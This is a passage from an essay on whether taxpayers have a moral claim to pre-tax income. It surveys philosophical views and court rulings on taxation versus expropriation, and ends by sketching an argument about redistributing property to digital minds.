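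Wendt expects some readers to find this scandalously conservative, and he qualifies it. He says entitlements under unjustifiable rules are probably weaker, so disobeying the rules may sometimes be permissible, and owners who lose out when a government reforms the rules may deserve no redress. He adds that rules that do more harm than good, such as those permitting slavery, create no entitlements at all.

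"More good than harm" is an easy test for a property system to pass, since the alternative seems to be no settled rules. Wendt accepts that even unjustifiable conventions will usually pass it. The test explains well why stealing is wrong in unjust countries, but it is much less useful for judging a legislature, because when a legislature replaces one useful set of rules with another, people have entitlements under the new set.

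### The canoe, the statue and the tax bill

Wendt uses an example of confiscation to work out what a legislature may not do. Robinson Crusoe builds a canoe while alone on his island. Later he lives in a society with property laws, and its government takes the canoe and gives it to someone else. Wendt thinks this infringes Crusoe's moral entitlement. He also thinks that the new owner gains a moral entitlement to the canoe, provided the society's conventions are useful overall, but that Crusoe keeps a *better claim* to it, so the law ought to give it back.

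The distinction between being entitled to a canoe and having the better claim to it sounds odd, but it explains why most of us would want Crusoe to go to court instead of taking the canoe at night. Such examples matter little for modern wealth, though. Nozick's theory would void almost every present title, so Wendt concludes that it can't be the whole truth about ownership.

In his other example, a woman legally owns the rocks in her garden and carves them into a statue, which the government then confiscates. She owned the rocks only because of a convention, but her claim to the statue also rests on the purpose of having property at all, which no convention created. If that purpose is to give people stable control over things, then owning rocks has to include being able to make something out of them and keep it. Any justifiable property system must give owners some control over what they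 have, some right to exclude others and some right to transfer it.

Wendt applies this to taxes. If a tax leaves people with too little control over their money, it defeats the purpose that gave property conventions their authority, and so it infringes an entitlement that is only partly conventional. This doesn't restore the pre-tax baseline. Suppose every justifiable tax system would leave a worker with between 55 and 80 out of 100, and the actual one leaves her with 30. She has a complaint, but nobody can say whether the government has taken 25 or 50 too much. The sculptor's loss is easier to state, because without the confiscation she would have the statue.

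Confiscation also differs from taxation because it is a one-off interference with otherwise stable holdings, so the owner can appeal to the rules under which she held her property. A taxpayer can't appeal to those rules, because they include the tax. By convention she is entitled only to what remains after it, and her employer has no power to pay her on any other terms. To argue that a tax is excessive, she has to appeal to what property is for.

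This contrast is useful, but a legislature could exploit it by passing a 100% tax on statues carved from garden rocks, which would be confiscation in the form of a rule. Wendt also measures a worker's conventional entitlement by the current tax rate, so he leaves open what a government owes to people who made plans under the previous one.

### Settled holdings among people who disagree

Unlike Wendt, Ira Lindsay, the legal scholar who defends horizontal equity, thinks pre-tax income has some weight of its own. In *Tax Fairness by Convention* (2016), he makes a Humean argument that people who disagree about justice still need to settle who holds what, and that their existing rules do this. He concludes that what people hold under those rules deserves some weight when a government assigns tax burdens, even if other rules would have been just as good.

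Suppose three neighbors, who hold 100, 60 and 40, need a flood wall that costs 30. One thinks everybody should have the same amount, another thinks the land rightfully belongs to her family, and the third thinks people should keep whatever the market pays them. If they have to settle this before they build anything, the flood will come before the wall is up. If they take their current holdings as given and argue only about how to split the 30, they might build it in time, and none of them has to concede that the holdings are just. They could pay 10 each, or they could pay in proportion to their holdings, which would be 15, 9 and 6.

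Murphy and Nagel would ask why the neighbors should treat holdings before tax as settled, when tax law is as much a part of the convention as contract law. One answer is that legislatures rewrite taxes almost every year, while the basic law of contract and ownership changes slowly. When citizens argue about this year's budget, it makes sense to hold the slower part fixed. This practical reason requires only a figure that everyone recognizes, even if that figure has no special moral status.

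The practical reason for respecting existing holdings is a reason not to reopen every title whenever the government needs money. It also supports taxing people with equal incomes equally unless there is a reason to treat them differently. But it doesn't show that a country must never redistribute. The neighbor with 40 can accept the present holdings to get a wall built and still campaign to change them. She may also wonder why peace should always be made on terms that suit the neighbor with 100.

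### Taxes that everyone has reason to accept

Gerald Gaus also begins with people who disagree, and reaches more restrictive conclusions about redistribution. *Coercion, Ownership, and the Redistributive State* (Gaus 2010) holds that a coercive law is justified only if every member of the public has sufficient reason to accept it. Each person compares a proposed law with having no law on the matter, and counts the coercion needed to enforce it among its drawbacks. If even one person reasonably judges the law worse than having no law, it is excluded. The remaining laws form what Gaus calls the eligible set.

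Here is an invented example with three possible tax rates.

| | First choice | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Small-state liberal** | 15% | 30% | No tax law | 45% |
| **Moderate** | 30% | 15% | 45% | No tax law |
| **Egalitarian** | 45% | 30% | 15% | No tax law |

All three people prefer a tax of 15% or 30% to none, so both are eligible. The 45% tax is not, because the small-state liberal would rather have no tax law. This rules out the egalitarian's first choice, but the small-state liberal's first choice stays eligible because the egalitarian prefers a small state to no state. Gaus argues in roughly this way that public justification "tilts" toward classical liberalism, the tradition that favors strong property rights and limited government, because the people who mind coercion most will veto the most laws.

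Gaus's argument doesn't require taxpayers to own their pre-tax income. Governments back taxes with penalties that include prison, and a threat of prison is coercive whoever owns the money. One might object that threats aim to deter people, whereas a government that taxes wages hopes people will keep working. Gaus replies with an episode from 1918, when Germany threatened the neutral Netherlands to get permission to ship materials across Dutch territory. Many observers thought Germany wanted the Dutch to refuse and enter the war. If so, Germany was still threatening the Dutch, even though it hoped the threat would fail.

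Gaus allows a range of liberal systems, including some egalitarian ones, and excludes socialism. A critical essay, *Gaus on Coercion and Welfare-State Capitalism*, describes the system he defends as welfare-state capitalism with a very low safety net. Rawls had rejected welfare-state capitalism. He thought a society could satisfy his principles of justice only by putting productive capital under democratic control or by spreading private ownership of it evenly among citizens. Gaus's later book *The Order of Public Reason* again favors classical liberalism. Matthew Lister's 2011 review reports this as the book's answer to how free and equal people should structure their society.

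The tilt depends on how we divide up the law. The table treats tax law as a separate question, with property law already in place. If people had to judge property and tax law together, as Murphy and Nagel think they should, the egalitarian might decide that private property with a 15% tax is worse than no law of private property at all, because it would use the police to keep poor people away from things they need and do little for them in return. She would then veto the 15% package, leaving only the 30% one. Gaus assumes that we can divide the law into areas and judge each separately, but he sets aside how to draw the lines. Someone who thinks that property and tax form a single system has no reason to accept a division in which property comes first.

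### Theories of justice that leave room for old principles

The legal scholars Kordana and Tabachnick agree with Murphy and Nagel that arguing about tax policy makes little sense without a theory of distributive justice. But they think the argument against traditional tax principles is powerful only under certain theories of justice.

On a *pre-institutional* theory, people have some moral claims, such as claims to property, before any institutions exist. On a *post-institutional* theory, people are entitled to whatever they would get under institutions that satisfy the right principles of justice. Murphy and Nagel's argument is less likely to persuade someone with a pre-institutional theory, who already has a baseline.

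The other distinction is between theories that require a government to maximize something, such as total welfare or the position of the worst-off group, and theories that don't. Suppose a theory requires only that nobody has less than 20. Three people earn 100, 60 and 5, so the poorest needs another 15. The government could collect all 15 from the highest earner, take 7.50 from each of the two higher earners, or divide the cost between them in proportion to their incomes. All these taxes satisfy the theory, so a principle like equal sacrifice could choose among them without conflicting with it. If the theory instead requires the government to make the poorest person as well off as possible, usually only one tax will satisfy it, and a principle of equal sacrifice could then only make the outcome worse by that standard.

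Kordana and Tabachnick suggest that Murphy and Nagel's case may be weaker for non-maximizing theories, and this seems right. Murphy and Nagel could reply that equal sacrifice is still measured from an arbitrary baseline. But when several taxes are equally just, choosing between them arbitrarily is harmless, and a method that most people find natural may be better than drawing lots.

A later article by the same pair, *Taxation, the Private Law, and Distributive Justice*, presses the point in the opposite direction. It argues that people with a post-institutional conception of property, such as followers of Rawls, have no principled reason to pursue distributive aims only through taxes and benefits. The private law, which covers areas like contracts and compensation for accidents, should serve those aims too. On this view, a follower of Rawls can't defend a contract rule on the independent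 ground that people ought to keep their bargains. This is a serious drawback, and it may lead some people to conclude that at least a few private claims come before the overall scheme.

### Claims to a thing and claims to a sum

James Penner thinks that both sides have let the word "property" mislead them. Penner (2005), in *Misled by ‘Property’*, argues that equating taxation with expropriation is a conceptual mistake, and that the reasons for having property rights have only a slight bearing on whether a tax is just. When a government expropriates a house, it demands that house. When it taxes the homeowner 5,000, it demands a certain value, and she can pay out of her salary, sell some shares or borrow. Penner separates both from confiscation, by which he means taking a whole class of goods for a reason connected with that class, such as alcohol during prohibition or the proceeds of crime.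 (Wendt uses the word more broadly, for any one-off taking.)

Feudal tenants often paid their dues in goods or labor. Penner argues that this is not a counterexample, because the lords wanted value and money was too scarce for them to collect it in cash. Once money became common, they converted the dues into cash payments.

The philosopher Leif Wenar objected that the two kinds of demand can be morally equivalent even if they differ conceptually. If Jane points a gun at Joe, who has a gold bar worth £50,000, it hardly matters whether she demands the bar or £50,000. Penner accepts that both demands need a justification, as all coercion does, but he thinks taxes and expropriations usually raise different questions of justice. This is a fair reply for ordinary taxes. When the government expropriates a house, we ask why it needs that particular house and what it will pay, whereas a tax raises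 the question of how to share a cost. But the difference shrinks as the tax rate rises. A tax equal to the value of everything Joe owned would leave him no better off than if the government had taken all his possessions.

Penner also thinks that Murphy and Nagel used a far more sweeping argument than they needed. They drew on Hobbes's picture of life without government to show that there would be no property to tax. Penner calls this "the equivalent of a nuclear weapon" because it threatens every other right as well. They needed to say only that property isn't the sole value and that property rules help people meet their obligations, including any obligation to pay tax. This narrower argument would have made *The Myth of Ownership* less exciting, but it would also have given Gordon and Tomasi less to attack.

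Other scholars think property does matter to debates about tax. *Taxing or Taking?* notes that people constantly appeal to property in public debate about tax, while property theorists rarely discuss tax. It argues that conceptual work on property is directly relevant.

Penner tests his view on the *saver's argument*, which holds that taxing investment income is unfair to people who save. Suppose two people each take home 100. One spends it at once. The other invests it for a year at 5% and, after a 20% tax on the return, has 104 instead of 105. Supporters of the argument say the tax penalizes her for waiting. If Penner is right, adding that the missing 1 was her property doesn't help her case. The question is how a government should treat savers compared with spenders, and a theory of ownership does little to answer it.

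### Disappointed expectations

People sometimes object to a change in the tax rules even when they don't object to the new rule itself. They may say that they had a legitimate expectation, meaning that they reasonably relied on the existing rules and that this gives the government some moral reason to honor their reliance or compensate them if it doesn't.

"Expect" has two senses here. I may expect rain, which is a prediction, and I may expect my brother to repay a loan, which is a demand I think I am entitled to make. I can still expect repayment in the second sense after I have stopped predicting it. Likewise, if a government breaks its promises every year, people will learn to predict it, but that doesn't give the government the right to break them.

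Bentham put expectation at the center of his theory of property. He thought expectations connect our present lives with our future ones, since we can make plans only if we can count on keeping things. An attack on property therefore leaves its victim with less, causes the pain of loss, makes other owners afraid of losing what they have, and discourages people from working. He still thought the distribution of property could change, but where equality conflicted with security, he wanted reformers to wait until owners died and promote equality through inheritance law.

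Bentham applied this to public revenue in his 1795 pamphlet *Supply without Burthen*. He proposed that the state should inherit when people died without close relatives, and he preferred this to a tax on inheritances. A distant cousin who never had any legal prospect of inheriting isn't disappointed when the treasury gets the money. But if the law makes him the heir and then taxes away half the estate, he feels robbed, even though he ends up with more.

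The example of Bentham's cousin shows how a pre-tax figure can hurt people even if it has no moral standing. It also suggests a limit to the argument from disappointment. A government could avoid most disappointment by deducting taxes before people ever saw the money, but an unfair tax would still be unfair if nobody noticed it. Some people also have expectations that nobody should satisfy. British slave owners had certainly relied on the law, and when Parliament abolished slavery in most of the empire in 1833, it set aside £20 million to compensate them and gave nothing to the people they had enslaved.

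### Legal change as a known risk

Economists have doubted whether reliance on old rules deserves any special protection. Louis Kaplow's *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions* (1986) compares changes in the law with other risks that investors face. A new regulation can ruin a factory, just as a new invention can. Governments don't normally compensate the owner for losses caused by an invention, and Kaplow argues that compensating owners for losses caused by a regulation would, like full insurance, lead them to take too little care.

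Suppose a chemical plant costs 100 to build. It will earn 130, or nothing if the government finds its product dangerous and bans it. If the chance of a ban is 40%, the plant will earn 78 on average (0.6 × 130), so nobody should build it. If the government promises to refund the 100 after a ban, the investor can expect 118 (0.6 × 130 + 0.4 × 100), so he builds the plant. The promise makes a bad investment profitable at public expense. The same reasoning is also an argument against *grandfathering*, which means letting existing owners keep the old rule.

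This argument is persuasive when the change responds to new information and the investor could have foreseen it, but less so in other cases. A legislature controls the risk it imposes in a way that no inventor controls the market, and a government that never has to compensate people for its changes may make too many of them. A plumber with one pension also can't spread his money over several countries as a large fund can. Nor does knowing about a risk take away a person's grounds for complaint. A man who walks through a dangerous park knows he may be robbed, but the robber still wrongs him. However, we say this because we think the wallet was his, so the example can't show that a taxpayer has the same sort of claim to last year's tax rate.

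Legal changes that seem to apply only to the future can also have retroactive effects, as Michael Graetz argued in *Legal Transitions* (1977). Suppose a building brings in 10,000 a year in rent, and buyers want a return of 4% after tax. With a 20% tax on rent, the owner keeps 8,000 a year, so the building sells for 200,000. If the rate rises to 50%, a buyer would keep only 5,000 a year and would pay no more than 125,000. The new law taxes only future rent, but the current owner loses 75,000 on the day it passes. The loss might be smaller in practice, because the tax could also push up rents or lower the return that buyers demand. So it isn't enough to say that a government may change the rules for the future but not retroactively.

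Rawls tied legitimate expectations to just institutions, so that people are entitled to what a just scheme has led them to expect. On this view, slave owners had no legitimate expectation of keeping their slaves, but the view gives little help to a pensioner in an ordinary, imperfect country. Alexander Brown (2017), in *A Theory of Legitimate Expectations*, instead asks whether a public body is responsible for having created the expectation, though he writes mainly about government agencies. A tax office that confirms in writing that a saver's rate will stay at 20% for five years is plainly responsible for her reliance on that rate, much more so than a finance minister who only announces this year's rates.

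How much people can reasonably expect also depends on how stable taxation could be. *Justifying Taxation* asks whether people can define and settle a power to raise revenue well enough to plan around it, or whether its limits will always be a "political football". In countries where every new government changes the rates, people can't reasonably expect them to stay the same. They can still reasonably expect notice of changes and a government that doesn't single out individual enemies.

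### A 20% rate that becomes 50%

A woman invested 100,000 of her taxed earnings ten years ago. Her investment is now worth 160,000, and she expects it to return 8,000 next year. The law has taxed returns at 20% throughout, with tax on growth in value due only when she sells. The legislature now introduces a 50% rate, which it could apply to three things.

| What the 50% rate applies to | Tax she expected | Tax she now owes | Difference |
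|---|---|---|---|
| Next year's return of 8,000 | 1,600 | 4,000 | 2,400 |
| Her past gain of 60,000, when she sells | 12,000 | 30,000 | 18,000 |
| Her whole capital of 160,000 | 12,000 | 80,000 | 68,000 |

The last row assumes that the tax on capital replaces the tax on her gain.

Few of these theorists would object to the change in the tax on future returns as such. Murphy and Nagel would ask whether the whole system is fair with the new rate in it. For Wendt, the rate infringes her entitlement only if it falls outside the range of justifiable taxes. Penner would add that the government is demanding a sum of money, not her shares. On Lindsay's view, she could complain if the law made her pay more than other people with the same income for no good reason. Kaplow would let the change stand without compensation, since she knew that rates can rise. Bentham would count her disappointment as a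 harm, which notice or a gradual increase could reduce. Gaus's standard is harder to meet, because one reasonable citizen who thinks the tax is worse than no tax can block it. Anyone who accepts the saver's argument would already have objected to the 20% rate.

She can no longer do anything about her past gain, however. If she had sold last year, she would have owed 12,000, so holding on has cost her 18,000, and Bentham's concern applies with more force. But her expectation is weaker than it looks, because the old law let her put off paying until she sold, and a government that agrees to wait for its money hasn't promised to keep the rate where it was. The legal scholar Richard Epstein, whom *Justifying Taxation* cites, notes that taxes on wealth are always sensitive to the date on which the law treats a gain as received. If she had already sold and paid the 12,000, a demand for another 18,000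 would be much harder to defend. Even then, Kaplow's argument about incentives would protect her only if the prospect of such demands made people invest too little.

The tax on her whole capital takes more than she has ever gained, leaving her with 80,000, which is 20,000 less than she put in. It probably infringes the partly nonconventional entitlement that Wendt describes, if anything does, because people can't have stable control over savings that a government may halve at any time. Lindsay's argument also counts against it, since a government that takes half of everyone's savings comes close to reopening the question of who holds what. Penner would still deny that the tax is expropriation, because the saver can choose which assets to sell. That seems correct, but it doesn't make the tax any more just. Murphy and Nagel can object if the tax makes the system unfair, but they could also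 support it in a country where most large fortunes came from wartime profiteering.

Economists have sometimes been attracted to such a levy because people can't go back and save less to avoid it. In theory, it would not weaken incentives if nobody foresaw it and everyone believed it would never recur. But Kaplow's own assumption that people anticipate legal change makes those conditions hard to believe. If savers think there is a 10% chance each year of losing half their capital, their expected loss is 5% a year, which cancels out a 5% return.

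## How courts separate taxation from expropriation

A government that wanted the sculptor's statue could tax it at 100%. It could also change the law so that anything carved from garden rocks belonged to the state, and then claim to have taken nothing that belonged to her. Constitutions that protect property seem vulnerable to this second approach because they rarely define property. Judges use ordinary law to determine what people own, and a legislature can change that law.

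### Relabeling private property

The Fifth Amendment's Takings Clause forbids the government to take private property for public use without just compensation. American courts hold that the U.S. Constitution doesn't create property interests, which come from existing rules such as state law. In *Webb's Fabulous Pharmacies, Inc. v. Beckwith* (1980), the U.S. Supreme Court limited states' power to redefine those interests. A company had bought the assets of a failing pharmacy business in Florida and deposited the price with a county court, because the business seemed to owe more than that. The deposit earned interest while the creditors waited. The court's clerk charged a fee for looking after the money, and the county also kept the interest, because a statute classed it as public money. The Supreme Court held that the county had taken the creditors' property. It reasoned that interest normally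 belongs to whoever owns the sum that earns it, and that a state can't turn private property into public property just by calling it public.

The same problem arose again in *Tyler v. Hennepin County* (2023), a U.S. Supreme Court case. Geraldine Tyler stopped paying the property tax on her Minneapolis condominium and came to owe about $15,000. About $2,300 of this was tax and the rest was interest and penalties, according to the National Taxpayers Union's *Minnesota tax officials lose 9-0 in Supreme Court in property tax case*. The county seized the condominium, sold it for $40,000 and kept all the money, including $25,000 that she didn't owe. Minnesota's statute divided such surpluses among public bodies and gave the former owner nothing. A federal appeals court ruled against her, reasoning that the statute had abolished any common-law right she might have had to the surplus.

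This is conventionalism about property in its strictest form, and all nine justices rejected it. They held that Tyler had a plausible claim under the Takings Clause. State law is an important source of property rights, but if it were the only one, a state could "sidestep the Takings Clause by disavowing traditional property interests" in whatever it wanted to take.

The justices therefore looked mostly to older law to decide what she had owned. The principle that a government may not take more from a taxpayer than she owes goes back at least to Magna Carta. A federal act of 1798 let tax collectors sell only as much of a tract of land as would cover the tax, ten states passed similar laws at about that time, and most states still return any surplus from the sale. Under the Court's own precedents, the surplus also belonged to the taxpayer. The county relied on a 1956 decision in favor of New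 York City, but the owner in that case had a way to claim the surplus, and Minnesota offered none. When a bank forecloses on a house in Minnesota, the homeowner gets whatever remains after the debt is paid, and the state respects the same right when it collects overdue income tax. The justices reasoned that the state could not deny this right only when it was keeping the money itself.

Each of these sources is itself a law or a long-standing practice, so the ruling supports natural property rights less than it first seems to. It fits better with the view that old and widely shared conventions can bind a legislature. The Court also took the tax for granted. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the taxpayer "must render unto Caesar what is Caesar's, but no more", and Minnesota's tax law determined how much she owed. If the county had lawfully raised everyone's property tax until Tyler owed $40,000,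 she would have had no surplus to claim.

In *Pung v. Isabella County*, decided on June 23, 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court again had to choose between baselines. The Pung family owed $2,241.93 in tax on a Michigan house assessed at $194,400, and the county auctioned it for $76,008 (Mayer Brown, *Supreme Court Holds That Delinquent Taxpayers Are Not Entitled to Recover Their...*, 2026). The county at first kept all the money. After *Tyler*, it clearly owed the family the surplus, but they argued that it owed them the house's market value.

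| Starting point | Due to the family after the tax debt |
|---|---|
| The county's original practice | $0 |
| The auction price | $73,766.07 |
| The assessed value | $192,158.07 |

All nine justices agreed that the auction price is "the proper baseline under the Takings Clause", at least when the county conducts the sale fairly (Fox News, *Michigan family who lost home over tax bill takes property rights case*). They sent the case back without deciding whether this sale had been fair (Pacific Legal Foundation, *Supreme Court says Michigan family may continue challenge after county took home*, 2026). Several justices wrote separately to stress that owners can still challenge unfair procedures (Karpchuk and Lycoyannis, *Pung v. Isabella County Clarifies the Post-Tyler Tax Foreclosure Landscape*, 2026).

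The ruling covers only tax sales. Inversecondemnation's *Pung decided just compensation may not always mean fair market value* (2026), a blog post by one of the family's lawyers, points out that the usual rules still apply to eminent domain, the power to force an owner to sell for a public purpose. A county that took the same house to build a road would therefore normally owe its market value. The difference makes some sense, because a tax debtor can avoid the sale by paying what she owes, while an owner in the path of a road can't. But it also means that the Constitution's protection depends partly on why the government takes the house.

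### A 98% tax on severance pay

The European Court of Human Rights has had to consider taxes that take nearly everything. Article 1 of Protocol 1 to the European Convention on Human Rights entitles everyone to the peaceful enjoyment of their possessions. A state may deprive people of possessions only in the public interest and under conditions set by law, but the article adds that none of this impairs a state's right to enforce the laws it deems necessary to secure the payment of taxes. The Court treats every tax as an interference with possessions, although the tax exception, read literally, might exempt any tax. The exception will usually justify the interference as long as the tax strikes a "fair balance" between the public interest and the individual's rights.

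The applicant in *N.K.M. v. Hungary* (European Court of Human Rights, 2013) had been a civil servant for thirty years when her ministry dismissed her in May 2011. By statute she was due eight months' salary as severance pay. A new law taxed the part above 3.5 million forints at 98%, so she kept about 48,000 of the 2.4 million above that threshold. The tax came to roughly 52% of the whole payment, when the general income tax rate was 16%.

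Hungary's Constitutional Court annulled the first version of the tax in October 2010, calling it excessive and punitive because it applied to people who had received only what the law promised them. Three weeks later Parliament passed the tax again, backdated it to 2005 and removed most tax questions from the court's jurisdiction. The court still annulled the backdating in May 2011. Within three days Parliament passed a version backdated only to January 2010. The ministry gave the applicant notice of dismissal thirteen days after this version took effect.

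The government argued that the employee had lost no existing possession, because her employer withheld the tax and she never received that money. The Strasbourg judges replied that she had already earned it, and that revenue must be acquired before it can be taxed. Murphy and Nagel would object to the second argument, since they deny that taxable income already belongs morally to the earner. The first argument is stronger, because a statute had promised her this sum in return for her service. The judges thought that a state which breaks such promises lightly will lose the trust of the people who work for it.

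The seven judges unanimously found a violation, but they declined to say that a 98% rate was too high in itself, and noted that top rates reach 75% in some countries. They objected that the tax fell on a small group whom the state, as their employer, had singled out, at about three times the general rate, when they had just lost their jobs. It also came into force only ten weeks before the applicant's employment ended, with no transitional period. Three of the judges added that they understood the judgment to leave intact the earlier case law, under which a tax breaches Article 1 only if it is arbitrary or has no reasonable foundation.

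The applicant asked for all the tax withheld, 2,365,229 forints, with interest. In setting the award, the judges noted that without the special tax she would probably have paid ordinary income tax on the whole sum. They awarded her a single amount, 11,000 euros, for both her financial loss and her distress, so it isn't possible to tell exactly how much they deducted for ordinary tax. But they clearly measured her loss against what she would have kept under Hungary's general tax law.

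Hungary could have reduced severance pay instead of taxing it. The judges accepted that a state may make such a cut if it is proportionate and doesn't discriminate. They thus applied much the same standard to a tax and to a pay cut, as Murphy and Nagel think one should.

### Half for the owner and half for the state

Article 14 of Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, guarantees property but leaves its content and limits to statutes. It also provides that the use of property should serve the public good and allows expropriation only under a law that provides for compensation. To stop the legislature from defining property away, German judges mainly require its rules to be proportionate.

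For a while, the courts also seemed to have found a numerical limit. In June 1995 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled on a wealth tax that owners paid on top of income tax. Its order, as quoted in a paper by the research service of the parliament, the Bundestag, required that the substance of property remain intact. The wealth tax therefore had to come out of the yield an asset could be expected to produce, and all the taxes on that yield together were to leave the owner with about half of it. If a property worth 1,000,000 should yield 40,000 a year and income tax already takes 15,000 of that, the state could collect up to about 5,000 in wealth tax, or 0.5% of the property's value.

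The idea of an even split came from the wording of Article 14, under which the use of property should "also" serve the public good. Taxpayers soon argued that the same ceiling applied to income tax. One business owner and his wife had a joint taxable income of 622,878 marks for 1994. The tax office demanded 260,262 marks in income tax and his municipality 112,836 in trade tax, a local tax on businesses, which together came to about 60% of that income. A finance court told the couple that the 1995 limit was binding for the wealth tax but only an aside for income tax, according to a judgment reproduced by the legal publisher Haufe.

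Germany's Federal Constitutional Court (2006) agreed that there was no general ceiling of one half. It still held that these taxes interfere with property and need a justification. Legislatures may tax high incomes heavily if the taxpayer keeps enough to use freely, but taxes must not typically be so high that economic success no longer shows in what people have left. The court also observed that a rate alone doesn't measure the burden, since the same rate produces a higher tax bill once the legislature abolishes deductions.

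Hungary's Constitutional Court still cited the abandoned ceiling against the severance tax in 2010. In 2013 the European Court of Human Rights listed Germany among the countries that had recently found tax rates above 50% unconstitutional, which is hard to reconcile with the 2006 order.

More recent German rulings have not revived it. In March 2025 the Federal Constitutional Court (2025) upheld the solidarity surcharge, which adds 5.5% to the income tax bills of high earners and helps pay for reunification. *German top court upholds reunification solidarity tax* (Crellin, 2025) reports that about the top 10% of earners still pay it, along with businesses and investors. The judges accepted that the legislature could exempt people with lower incomes.

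A few months earlier, the Federal Constitutional Court had upheld a law that took surplus revenue from certain electricity producers after Russia's invasion of Ukraine and passed it on to consumers (*Constitutional complaints of operators of renewable energy power plants challenging the redistribution*, 2024). The court decided the case under the freedom to practice an occupation, so the ruling has little direct bearing on property. It still helps explain what was wrong with the Hungarian law, because both laws singled out a group. The electricity producers had received a windfall from the emergency that the law addressed, whereas the dismissed civil servant had done nothing to cause Hungary's budget problems.

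### One permissible tax

American courts are more reluctant to interfere with tax rates. The Supreme Court rejected a constitutional challenge to the progressive income tax in 1916, in *Brushaber v. Union Pacific Railroad*. Richard Epstein nevertheless argues that progressive taxation violates the Takings Clause, and *The Natural Property Rights Straitjacket* (Kades 2018) sets out his reasoning. On his account, a state has only the powers that individuals could give it, and no individual may tax a neighbor, so every tax takes property. The state can compensate people with public services such as policing and roads, but only if each taxpayer gets back roughly what she pays. Epstein assumes that the benefits of these services rise in proportion to income, and concludes that everyone should pay the same percentage of income.

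Suppose public services are worth 20% of income to everybody. Someone who earns 20,000 receives services worth 4,000, and someone who earns 400,000 receives services worth 80,000. Under a progressive tax of 10% on the first person and 30% on the second, the second pays 120,000. On Epstein's theory, the state has taken 40,000 from her without compensation.

Kades replies that the same reasoning would also rule out regressive taxes, which take a larger percentage from the poor. If the state charges the poorer person 30%, she pays 6,000 for services worth 4,000, so it takes 2,000 from her. According to 2015 figures that Kades cites, nearly every American state had a regressive tax system overall, largely because poorer people spend more of their income on things subject to sales tax. In Washington State, the poorest fifth of households paid about 17% of their income in state and local taxes,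 and the richest 1% paid about 3%. Judges who followed Epstein consistently would have to strike down these systems along with the federal income tax, and legislatures could impose only a flat tax.

That is a serious objection to the theory as constitutional law. It is weaker as a moral argument, because a believer in natural rights could welcome the flat tax and answer that rights are meant to restrict legislatures. Kades has a better reply to that person: a flat tax has to be a percentage of something, and Epstein's theory doesn't determine what. A 1% tax on wealth, for example, is flat on wealth but can be steeply progressive on income. Someone with an income of 50,000 and wealth of 100,000 pays 1,000, or 2% of her income, while someone with an income of 500,000 and wealth of 10 million pays 100,000, or 20%. The assumption about benefits is also doubtful. Epstein concedes that a progressive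 tax would be right if the benefits of government rose faster than income, but Kades finds no attempt to measure whether they do.

Kades still thinks that the Takings Clause limits taxation. Calvin Massey, who shares Epstein's view of progressive rates, imagined a 100% income tax on Bill Gates alone, which almost everyone would call a taking. Thomas Cooley, a nineteenth-century judge, had explained that the state uses eminent domain to take a particular parcel it needs, whereas it uses taxes to make people generally contribute. Kades develops this distinction into his Continuous Burdens Principle, under which a tax becomes a taking if the burden jumps sharply between people in similar economic circumstances. The tax on Gates is a taking because the next-richest person pays so much less, but an ordinary progressive tax is not, because its burden rises gradually.

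The Hungarian tax fails too, since a private employee with the same severance pay owed only 16%. But the principle is easy to get around. Kades says it would forbid a 25% tax on the top tenth of earners if everyone else paid nothing. If the top tenth starts at 200,000, someone who earns exactly that would owe 50,000, while someone who earns slightly less would owe nothing. A legislature could remove this jump by taxing only income above 200,000, and could then set the rate at 98%. To object to that rate, a court would need a test of proportion like the German one.

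### How far the tests protect a taxpayer

These cases yield three tests for a tax: whether it falls on people generally or on a group that the legislature had no good reason to single out, whether people had fair notice, and whether the burden is proportionate. Compensation becomes due once a court has decided that a measure is a taking. It can't be a fourth test, because a government that had to refund every tax would raise no revenue.

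The saver whose tax rate rises from 20% to 50% would have little hope of protecting next year's return in court. For her past gain she could cite *N.K.M.*, where the judges thought that taxing income at a much higher rate than when it arose might unreasonably defeat people's expectations. Her case would be weaker than the civil servant's, since everyone with such gains would face the same rate. A surprise levy of half of everybody's capital would single no one out and involve no jump in the burden, so she would have to rely on the lack of notice and on proportionality. In Germany, the court's concern for the substance of property in its 1995 order would also help her.

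The way judges reason gives some support to Murphy and Nagel's critics. The European and German courts treat income tax as an interference with something the taxpayer already owns, and ask the state to justify it. *Tyler* also establishes that the statute in force doesn't by itself settle what a person owns, which counts against the claim that property is whatever the tax system makes it. But judges have to apply texts that protect "property" or "possessions", whether or not those texts start from the right baseline. They also defer to legislatures on tax because they think elected politicians are better placed to judge local needs, so a court that upholds a tax hasn't necessarily found it fair.

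The remedies fit Murphy and Nagel's view better. Tyler could claim what remained after her tax debt, and the Strasbourg judges compared the civil servant's position with what she would have kept under the general income tax. Both courts compared the state's action with its ordinary rules, or with older rules that most states still follow, and neither treated pre-tax value as the amount the owner was entitled to keep. A legislature may also change its ordinary rules, and under this case law an owner can seldom stop a change that applies to everyone, comes with reasonable notice and leaves people enough.

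## Rewriting tax and property rules in favor of digital minds

A legislature could decide that part of what humans own should go to digital minds, and raise the money through a general tax announced years in advance. Courts would have little ground to stop it, but humans might still object that the wealth was theirs. Murphy and Nagel's view that property is a legal convention seems to answer that objection. But they were writing about taxes among people, and no published work appears to apply that view to digital minds. Anyone making the argument has to assemble it from premises that philosophers have defended for other purposes.

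Two works come close to making this argument. Shulman and Bostrom observe that digital minds could multiply until they formed an enormous majority, and that democratic principles would then entitle them to control "the system of property rights". This treats property rules as something voters may rewrite, but leaves open whether humans have a claim to their wealth that precedes the rules. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026) treats distribution as part of the system of production and ownership rather than as a later correction, much as Murphy and Nagel treat tax. But the theory is about human flourishing, and Ruan would reconsider whose flourishing counts only if credible evidence of artificial sentience emerged.

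Put together, the argument runs like this:

1. Rules that could have been different determine what humans own, and tax law is one of them. *(Murphy and Nagel)*
2. People are morally entitled only to what they would have under just rules. *(Murphy and Nagel)*
3. Rules are just only if everyone within the scope of justice has good enough reason to accept them. *(Rawls and many other liberals)*
4. Digital minds with moral status may fall within that scope. *(Disputed)*
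5. So a new rule that favors digital minds is not a taking merely because it leaves humans with less. *(New, from 1 to 4)*

### The rules behind human holdings

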